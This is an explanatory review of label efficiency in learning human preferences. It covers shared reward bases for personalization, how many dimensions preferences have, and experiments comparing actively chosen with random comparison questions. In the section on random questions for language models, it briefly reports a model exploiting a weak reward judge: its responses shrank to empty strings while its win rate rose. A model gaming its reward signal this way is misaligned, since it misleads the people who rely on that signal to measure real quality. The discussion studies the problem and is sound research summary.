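AMPLe, a method from *Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization* (Oh, Lee and Ok, 2025), uses uncertainty about a person's preferences to choose which questions to ask. It learns the person's weights over a given set of preference dimensions, starting with all possible weights equally likely. Each candidate question compares two responses, and some weights favour the first while the rest favour the second. AMPLe's rule is based on generalised binary search, which selects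 the question that splits the remaining probability most evenly between these two groups of weights.

Because people make mistakes, Oh and colleagues limit how far one answer can reduce the probability of any set of weights. Suppose two sets are equally likely, and an answer multiplies the probability of the first by 1 and of the second by 0.2. The second set still has a probability of one in six, and one opposite answer makes the two equally likely again. If the factor were 0, one mistaken answer would rule out the second set permanently. Oh and colleagues report that AMPLe needed few comparisons in experiments on text generation. AMPLe does not learn the bases, so somebody has to provide the dimensions.

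### The label budget

Suppose the shared stage costs B comparisons, each of U people then answers q questions, and a separate reward model would take N comparisons per person. Sharing requires fewer comparisons in total if

B + qU < NU, or U > B / (N − q).

PReF's simulations suggest q = 15 and N = 500. The shared stage used 8,400 answers for Attributes and about 110,000 for PRISM. Sharing then pays from 18 people with the smaller number and from 227 with the larger one. The table shows the total number of comparisons:

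| People | Separate models | Shared, B = 8,400 | Shared, B = 110,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5,000 | 8,550 | 110,150 |
| 100 | 50,000 | 9,900 | 111,500 |
| 1,000 | 500,000 | 23,400 | 125,000 |
| 10,000 | 5,000,000 | 158,400 | 260,000 |

These figures are rough, because the 500 comes from one experiment and the two data sets differ in difficulty. They also leave out that the people who provide the shared answers get their own weights in the process. In Attributes, 84 people gave 100 answers each, which is already far fewer than 500.

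Factorization still requires many labels at the shared stage, because the network φ has to learn how rewards depend on text. This is the same problem as before, with K outputs instead of one. In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, the bases kept improving as the number of simulated answers grew. GPT-4o supplied those answers. At Gleave and Irving's five minutes per comparison, 110,000 answers would take one person more than four years of full-time work.

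An alternative is to use one reward model for everyone, which requires no answers from new people. Asking each new person q questions is worthwhile only if personal weights predict people's choices better than the common reward does.

### How many dimensions preferences have

Preferences could be low-dimensional because few features matter to people in general, or because people differ from one another in only a few directions. The first would reduce the number of comparisons needed in the shared stage, and the second would reduce the number of questions each new person has to answer. For example, nearly everyone may dislike false, rude and irrelevant answers, but if they all dislike them equally, there are no individual differences to learn.

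Shenfeld and colleagues tried different numbers of bases on their PRISM data, with 40 answers per new person. Using more than six bases brought little improvement, and the strength of the patterns in the table also levelled off at about six. This suggests people differ in about six directions, but these people were simulated from short profiles and may be simpler than real ones. Forty answers may also be too few to estimate more than six weights, even if more would be useful.

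Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, looked for features that explain people's recorded choices. For each of seven data sets, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that described the difference between two responses using a few features from a list of 32, typically about four. The features included using emojis, refusing a request and giving direct advice. They then predicted people's choices from these features alone.

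Accuracy was measured by AUC, a score on which guessing gets 0.5 and perfect prediction gets 1. The features averaged 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a language model with 3 billion weights trained as a reward model. On average over the data sets, the features achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, an earlier version of the work, concluded that 5 to 10 concepts explain much of what can be predicted in six data sets.

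A few features can therefore explain most of what a reward model learns from one data set. But Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics, which might need many more features. Most of the features were specific to one data set, and some had opposite effects in different data sets. For instance, Reddit users preferred an informal tone, but PRISM's participants disliked it. Bases that covered all seven data sets would probably need far more than 32 features.

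Movva and colleagues measured how much people differ by giving each person their own weight for each feature. They used Community Alignment, a large international dataset that records who made each choice. People differed most on whether a response uses paragraphs instead of bulleted lists. The weights for this feature had a standard deviation of 0.42 between people, compared with 0.22 for the next most divisive feature. Most people preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs.

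Adjusting only this weight for each person raised the AUC by up to 1.1 percentage points after 16 conversations, a small but statistically significant gain. When Movva and colleagues had only a few conversations per person, picking those in which the two responses differed most in this respect helped more than picking at random.

Even one personal weight takes many answers to learn. If the two responses in each question differ by one standard deviation of the feature, the standard error of the estimated weight can't fall below about 2/√n after n answers. Reducing it to 0.42 therefore takes at least about 23 answers, and reducing it to 0.22 takes at least about 83. With fewer answers, the error in a person's estimated weight is larger than the typical difference between people. If the responses differ by twice as much, the minimums fall to about 6 and 21.

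### Separating common and personal preferences

Eldagla and colleagues tested directly whether personal weights are useful. Their method, Reward Basis Decomposition, splits each person's weights into two parts:

w_u = w̄ + δ_u.

Each person's weights are the sum of w̄, which is the same for everyone, and δ_u, the person's deviation from it. Setting all the deviations to zero leaves one reward model for the whole population, and comparing its accuracy with the full model's shows how much the deviations contribute. The weights can be negative, unlike in LoRe, so one basis can represent two people with opposite tastes.

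For 200 people from Community Alignment, with a median of 225 comparisons each, the full model was about three percentage points more accurate than the pretrained reward model. All of this improvement came from the common part, since removing the deviations changed the accuracy by less than 0.1 points. The result was the same without a penalty on the deviations, and for the people who had given the most answers.

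Eldagla and colleagues then kept the bases and common weights fixed and learned the deviations of 60 new people:

| Answers from the new person | Common weights only | With personal deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% |

The pretrained reward model scored 63.8%, so using it without collecting any answers from the 60 people would have served them at least as well. On PRISM, too, a person's own weights predicted their answers no better than another person's weights did.

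A method that can't find personal preferences would give the same result, so Eldagla and colleagues also tested theirs on data with preferences they had built in. With 60 simulated people who often disagreed, each person's own weights were about 40 percentage points more accurate than another person's. When they changed the numbers that represent PRISM's responses so that two groups had opposite preferences along one direction, the method's accuracy rose from 54% to 83%.

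The second test used a very strong signal, half as large as the typical overall difference between two responses. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, that is about 32 times the average difference along a random direction. The method can therefore find large disagreements, but Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss subtle ones. They also used a single pretrained model to represent the responses, and another model might capture personal tastes better.

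These results are compatible with the small gain that Movva and colleagues found in Community Alignment. They adjusted one weight, which they already knew to be divisive, and kept it close to the average unless a person's answers gave evidence for moving it. Eldagla and colleagues adjusted eight weights at once, and the combined errors can outweigh a gain of about one point. People in these data sets differ from one another much less than the simulated people for whom PReF needed only 15 questions.

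### People outside the shared basis

Like hand-chosen features, learned bases can leave out something that a person cares about. They are also biased towards preferences that many people share.

Suppose 1,000 people all judge the same 1,000 pairs, and ten of them share an unusual preference that raises or lowers their probability of choosing the first response by 10 percentage points, depending on the pair. The strength of this pattern in the table, its singular value, is 0.1 × √(10 × 1,000) = 10. By a standard result on random matrices, the randomness of yes/no answers hides any pattern weaker than about 0.5 × (1,000 × 1,000)^(1/4), or 16. At least 25 people would have to share the preference for the decomposition to detect it, even with 1,000 answers from each person. Training the network jointly with the weights may recover some of these patterns, because the network can connect pairs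 with similar texts.

LoRe can represent fewer people's preferences because each person's weights on the bases must be positive and add up to 1. If one basis gives brevity a coefficient of 1 and another gives it a coefficient of 3, every personal reward gives it a coefficient between 1 and 3, so LoRe can't represent somebody who likes long answers, even though the bases measure brevity.

In the method of Lee and colleagues, a person with unusual preferences can get the same weights as a typical person, because the weights depend only on how much closer the person is to one basis than to another. With a temperature of 1, someone at squared distances of 10 and 12 from two bases gets weights of 88% and 12%, even though they are far from both. Someone at squared distances of 0 and 2, who matches the first basis perfectly, gets the same weights. The method therefore assigns equal confidence to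 its reward estimates for both people.

A program could check whether the bases suit a person by asking extra questions and comparing the answers with the model's predictions. Ten questions are too few, because a model that is right 67% of the time usually gets about seven right, and pure guessing gets seven or more right 17% of the time.

People outside the basis could still get a separate reward model, at the full cost of N comparisons. If a share f of people need one, sharing requires fewer comparisons in total when

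U > B / ((1 − f)N − q).

With B = 110,000, N = 500 and q = 15, the minimum number of people rises from 227 to 253 if 10% of them need individual models, and to 469 if half do. These figures hold only if the program can identify those people without asking many more questions.

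## Active against random questions in experiments

People whose preferences don't fit a shared set of bases need their own reward models, and choosing the questions instead of asking them at random might reduce the number of comparisons those models need. For neural networks, choosing the questions has sometimes saved many labels, sometimes saved none, and sometimes made the results worse. The largest reported reduction, a factor of ten, is only partly due to the choice of questions.

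### The experiments of 2017

Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents that had no access to the true reward. People spent between half an hour and five hours per task comparing clips.

| Task | Comparisons by people | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 each | Nearly as good as training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Clear progress in most games, but no success on the first level of Qbert |
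| Backflips by a one-legged robot | 900 | Repeated backflips with upright landings |
| Running on one leg | 800 | Success |
| Keeping level with other cars in the game Enduro | About 1,300 | Success for much of the game |

These numbers are far smaller than the billions of answers that a flexible reward function of ten inputs can require. However, the robots' true rewards were simple, at most quadratic functions of quantities such as distances and speeds. The Atari players had to learn from images and received about eight times as many comparisons.

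To choose the questions, the program drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed and kept the ones on which its three networks' predictions varied most. Christiano and colleagues then repeated the training with random questions. A simulated annotator, which always preferred the clip with the higher true reward, gave 700 answers for each robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game. Choosing the questions had mixed effects, and on some tasks the agent performed worse than it did with random ones. Christiano and colleagues call their measure of uncertainty crude and suggest estimating the value of each answer instead.

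The timing of the questions had a clearer effect than how they were selected. One version collected all its comparisons at the start of training, and the agent later reached situations they had not covered. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so the rallies became very long. Collecting comparisons throughout training prevents this, even if the questions are random, because they are then about the agent's latest behaviour. An experiment that tests active learning against a program that collects everything in advance can therefore mix the effect of selection with the effect of timing.

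### Seven possible explanations

Clarke (2019), in *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment*, a master's dissertation at Oxford, tried to find out why the 2017 results were mixed. Most of the experiments used CartPole, a simple task in which a moving cart has to keep a pole upright. A simulated annotator answered, and Clarke counted the labels needed to solve the task. At first, none of four acquisition functions did better than random questions, including information gain and the disagreement measure from 2017. Clarke considered seven explanations:

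| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The program keeps training old networks | Retrain them from scratch after each batch of answers | Chosen and random questions both worked better |
| It chooses too many questions at once | Choose one at a time instead of ten | Chosen questions worked better |
| It uses the wrong acquisition function | Try four functions | No significant advantage over random questions |
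| It uses the wrong method to estimate uncertainty | Try dropout instead of an ensemble | No significant advantage over random questions |
| Its uncertainty estimates are poor | Fill half the pool with copies of one pair | Information gain worked about as well as before, but random questions did badly |
| The task is too easy | Try a simple grid with a goal | No advantage over random questions |
| Informative behaviour is too rare | Add a trap to the grid | Chosen questions needed fewer labels |

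After Clarke improved the training, CartPole took only about 30 labels to solve. Clarke suspects that the networks' uncertainty estimates are unreliable with so few labels, so an active learner has barely begun to choose good questions by the time the task is solved.

The two grid tasks show how much it can matter how often informative behaviour occurs. In the simple grid, 17% of the clips from an agent moving at random reached the goal, so about 28% of random pairs contained exactly one success. Comparing the clips in such a pair reveals that the goal is good. In the grid with a trap, only 1% of clips reached the goal and 4% ended in the trap, so about 90% of random pairs showed two clips in which nothing happened, and only 2% included a success.

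Because the program chooses from ten candidate pairs per question, it can raise the share of useful questions at most tenfold. In the simple grid, perfect choices could raise that share from 28% to 100%, a factor of 3.6. In the grid with a trap, they could raise the share of questions that include a success from 2% to 20%. But if only one pair in 5,000 included a success, then even with perfect choices, only one question in 500 would include one.

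Clarke concludes that active learning helps most when a task needs many labels and the agent produces informative behaviour uncommonly, but often enough for some of it to enter the pool of possible questions. In Enduro, for example, an agent that drives at random almost never overtakes another car. The human annotators in Christiano and colleagues' 2017 experiment got around this by rewarding any progress towards overtaking, but the simulated annotator did not reward such progress.

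The evidence for this conclusion is limited. Clarke ran the experiment only once on the simple grid and three times on the grid with a trap, and was unsure whether the results would apply to more complicated tasks.

### Random questions for language models

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026; a different team from AMPLe's) tested active learning on language models with 1.7 to 7 billion weights. It used online DPO, in which the language model writes several responses to each prompt, a judge compares some of them, and the model learns from the judge's choices before it writes the next batch. As in ActiveDPO, the reward comes from changes in the language model's own probabilities.

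The active version first selects the prompts with the highest entropy, meaning those for which the model's responses are least predictable. It then selects the pairs of responses with the largest difference in this derived reward. The random version uses the same number of labels and differs only in selecting pairs at random.

For harmlessness, Oh and colleagues combined three language models with four judges and ran each combination three times. The judges were three reward models and GPT-5-mini, and each also estimated how often the trained model's responses beat those of the original model. The active and random versions each had the higher average win rate in six of the 12 combinations. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, the random version had the higher win rate for all three models, by as much as 85% to 66%. The active version also had no consistent advantage in tests of helpfulness and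 general instructions.

Each round of selection and training took about 181 seconds for the active version, compared with 9 seconds for the random one. If people spent five minutes on each comparison, saving one comparison per round would make up for the extra time. However, the active version did not consistently save comparisons in these experiments.

Active selection did help in some fragile cases. The table shows the results for Gemma-2B, a model with 2 billion weights. Changes in general ability are percentage-point changes in average accuracy on seven standard tests.

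| Judge | Win rate: random / chosen | Change in general ability: random / chosen |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, a weak reward model | 79% / 97% | −12.4 / −0.4 |
| Beaver, a reward model for safety | 55% / 76% | −9.6 / +0.1 |
| Skywork, a strong reward model | 74% / 73% | +0.3 / +0.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 69% / 65% | +0.3 / +0.8 |

Some random runs with DeBERTa and Beaver collapsed. For Llama-3.2-3B with DeBERTa, for example, random questions gave an average win rate of 74% with a standard deviation of 39 points, which would fit two runs at about 96% and one at about 29%. The active runs had a standard deviation of only 0.3 points. Three runs are too few to estimate how often such collapses happen.

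A high win rate can be a symptom of collapse. In one example with Beaver as the judge, Gemma-2B's responses got shorter until they were all empty, while its win rate rose above 70%. Another model, trained with DeBERTa, answered a question about the chemical naphthalene with a claim about an election. Choosing the questions may have partly protected against a bad judge, and this protection matters less when the judge is good.

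Oh and colleagues suspect that modern language models have already learned so much that random pairs of their responses are informative enough. This is plausible, but their selection rule may also explain the result. Neither of its two steps estimates uncertainty about the reward. A request for a poem can have high entropy because many poems would be equally good. A large difference in derived reward means the model already expects a particular answer. If the model is 95% confident in an answer and that confidence is well calibrated, the answer provides at most 0.29 bits of information on average. The results are therefore evidence against this rule, the only one Oh and colleagues tested, but not against information gain.

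### A tenfold saving at Google DeepMind

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, report a much better result for a Gemma model with 9 billion weights. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger language model, played the annotator. It had learned from real human feedback, and it chose between responses at random with the probabilities of the Bradley–Terry model. Asghari and colleagues had 200,000 prompts for training, with one comparison per prompt, and tested four methods:

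- **Offline:** The original model writes all the responses. The program trains a reward model on the comparisons, then uses it to train the language model.
- **Periodic:** The program repeats this process after every 25,600 comparisons, each time collecting new responses from the latest language model.
- **Online:** The program updates both models after every 64 comparisons. The language model writes 16 responses to each prompt, and the program picks two at random for the annotator.
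- **Information-directed exploration:** The program works as in the online method but chooses the two responses by how uncertain it is about the answer.

Information-directed exploration needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the win rate that the offline method reached with 200,000. At five minutes per comparison, this would reduce the labelling from about eight years of full-time work to less than ten months.

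### Epistemic neural networks

The program estimates its uncertainty with an epistemic neural network. This network takes a prompt x, a response y and a number Z, called the epistemic index. Each value of Z gives a different plausible reward for the same response. If the rewards vary a lot with Z, the uncertainty is high.

In Asghari and colleagues' version, Z = 0 gives the best estimate, r₀. For Z from 1 to 100, the reward is

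r(x, y, Z) = r₀(x, y) + p_Z(x, y) + d_Z(x, y).

p_Z is a small network with fixed random weights, and d_Z is a small network trained on the annotator's answers. All of these small networks take as input the large network's summary of the prompt and response.

Suppose r₀ scores response A one unit above response B. The random network p₁ adds 2 to this difference and p₂ subtracts 2, giving 3 and −1. If the annotator has answered many similar questions, d₁ has learned to subtract about 2 and d₂ to add about 2, so both versions return to a difference of about 1. If the annotator has answered no similar questions, d₁ and d₂ have not learned these corrections, so one version predicts a 95% chance that the annotator will prefer A and the other predicts 27%. The annotator's answer would show which prediction is closer to the truth.

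Sixteen responses make 120 possible pairs, and for each question the program selects the pair whose predicted probability varies most over the 100 values of Z. Christiano and colleagues used essentially the same rule in 2017, but with three versions of the reward instead of 100 and ten candidate pairs per question instead of 120.

Gleave and Irving suspected that the members of their ensembles were too similar, and this method may also avoid that problem. The fixed random networks make the versions differ from the start, and training removes the differences only where there are relevant answers. The small networks add well under 5% to the number of weights, so the method takes far less memory than 100 separate language models. It can still miss a distinction that the shared summary leaves out.

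An example from Asghari and colleagues shows why random pairs can waste labels. The prompt asks whether a comment about water in food is positive or negative. The lowest-scoring pair is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The highest-scoring pair is "positive" and "Neutral.", so the annotator's choice shows which answer is better.

### Online updating and the choice of questions

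The tenfold saving comes from both updating the models online and choosing the questions. The fairest way to test the effect of choosing the questions is to compare information-directed exploration with the online method, which asks about random pairs. The part of the network that calculates the reward is also larger in information-directed exploration, but the larger version did not improve the other methods.

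Asghari and colleagues conclude that online updating and choosing the questions each bring very large gains, but they state the tenfold figure only for the combination. The saving from choosing the questions could be much smaller. For example, if the online method needed 50,000 labels to match the offline method (an invented figure), online updating would reduce the number of labels by a factor of 4, and choosing the questions would reduce it by a further factor of 2.5.

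The offline method is also easy to improve on. Its reward model learns only from the original model's responses, so it may judge the improved model's responses badly, much as the Pong player's reward model failed when all the questions came early. The online methods also depend on a change to the training that is unrelated to choosing questions. Asghari and colleagues add a small positive constant to the training signal for every response, because without it the language model gets better at first and then suddenly much worse.

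They also project that with one million labels their method would match an offline method with one billion. This thousandfold saving is an extrapolation. They fitted the curve

win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

to the results of each method, where n is the number of labels and a and b are constants. One billion labels is 5,000 times as many as the offline method actually received.

The projection depends heavily on b. A tenfold saving at 20,000 labels can grow to a thousandfold at one million only if b is about 2.2 times as large for the new method as for the offline one. If b were 1.5 times as large, the saving would be about 70-fold. The curve also assumes that both methods would eventually win every comparison with the original model.

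Asghari and colleagues say they did not aim to describe their methods in enough detail for others to reproduce the results, so another group would find it difficult to check how much of the reduction in comparisons comes from the choice of questions.

### Looking for large differences in quality

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared nine ways of choosing pairs of responses to label under the same conditions. Thirty language models of very different abilities responded to each prompt, and another language model acted as the annotator. An epistemic neural network estimated the quality of each response and the uncertainty of that estimate. Melikidze and colleagues then used the labelled pairs to train a language model with DPO and, separately, a new reward model, each with 8 billion weights.

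The table shows the improvement over the starting model in percentage points for six of the nine rules. The language model's score is an average over four tests, and the reward model's score comes from a single benchmark. Melikidze and colleagues treat a difference as significant if it is at least 0.8 points for the language model or 2 points for the reward model.

| How the program chooses the pair | Language model | Reward model |
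|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| The pair with the most uncertain answer | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two responses that are both likely to be good | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| One that is likely to be good and one that is likely to be bad | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| The pair with the largest plausible difference in quality | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Always the same large model against the same small one | 13.7 | 10.0 |

Choosing the most uncertain pair produced a significantly worse language model than choosing at random. It improved the reward model by 1.9 points, just short of significance. Choosing the pair with the largest plausible difference worked much better for both models. This rule adds the uncertainty to the estimated difference, so a pair with a difference of 1 and an uncertainty of 3 scores 4, and is chosen over a pair with a difference of 3 and an uncertainty of 0.5, which scores 3.5. The program therefore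 favors pairs with a clear winner but still includes some uncertain ones.

The language model performed better with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen for their large differences than with 60,000 random pairs. The reduction was much smaller for the reward model, which needed about 40,000 chosen pairs, a third fewer, to match the full set.

A language model trained with DPO learns to imitate the better response and avoid the worse one, so a pair can be useful to it even if everyone could predict which response the annotator would choose. The clearest example is the last row of the table, where the program assumes that the large model's response is better and needs no annotator, yet the language model improved more than with any other rule. Much of the improvement in language models therefore cannot come from learning what the annotator prefers. The reward model trained on the same pairs did far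 worse than one trained on random pairs, probably because all the pairs came from the same two models.

### How the results of 2026 fit together

The results of Oh and colleagues and of Asghari and colleagues are compatible because the two studies used different baselines. Oh and colleagues compared chosen questions with random ones when both versions learned online. Asghari and colleagues measured their tenfold saving against offline training, so it includes the benefit of learning online, which both versions had in the comparison by Oh and colleagues.

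The training methods also differ. Asghari and colleagues trained a separate reward model, whose uncertainty the program could estimate. When they trained the language model online without a reward model, it did only somewhat better than the offline method. Oh and colleagues used DPO throughout, which has no separate reward model, so Asghari and colleagues would also have expected smaller gains there.

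Their selection rules have little in common either. The DeepMind program selects for disagreement between 100 versions of the reward, while the other selects for unpredictable responses and a large difference in the derived reward. Melikidze and colleagues found that selecting for large differences can work very well with DPO, but their responses came from 30 models of very different quality. When one model writes all the responses, as in Oh and colleagues' experiments, there may be few large differences.

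But a good estimate of uncertainty doesn't guarantee that a reward model will need fewer comparisons. Melikidze and colleagues also used an epistemic neural network, and choosing the most uncertain pairs did not significantly improve their reward model. The benefit may depend on the rest of the training method. In Zhou and Biyik's robot tasks, for instance, choosing questions by information gain helped an ensemble a lot, while PreferenceEKF did about as well with random questions. Comparing several selection rules with random choice within the DeepMind training method would show more directly how much the choice of questions matters.

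### People instead of simulated annotators

All five of these studies compared chosen questions with random ones using answers supplied by a program. Christiano and colleagues also collected answers from people, but only for questions their program had chosen.

Experiments with simulated annotators can overstate how much active learning would help with human annotators. A simulated annotator usually answers according to a single reward function, which is also the assumption behind the reward model. Using recorded answers from people, neither Zhou and Biyik nor Gleave and Irving found a significant benefit from choosing questions actively rather than at random.

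People may also find the chosen questions harder. In many of the 2017 Atari games, 5,500 human answers worked about as well as 3,300 simulated ones, partly because people made mistakes. When people said they couldn't compare two clips, the program discarded the question. If networks disagree most about confusing clips, choosing questions by disagreement will produce more mistakes and more discarded questions. People may take longer to answer these questions too, so choosing them this way could reduce labeling time by less than it reduces the number of labels.

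Among experiments with people answering live, the mini-golf study by Bıyık and colleagues still shows the clearest benefit of active over random questions. It used a Gaussian process with two inputs rather than a neural network.
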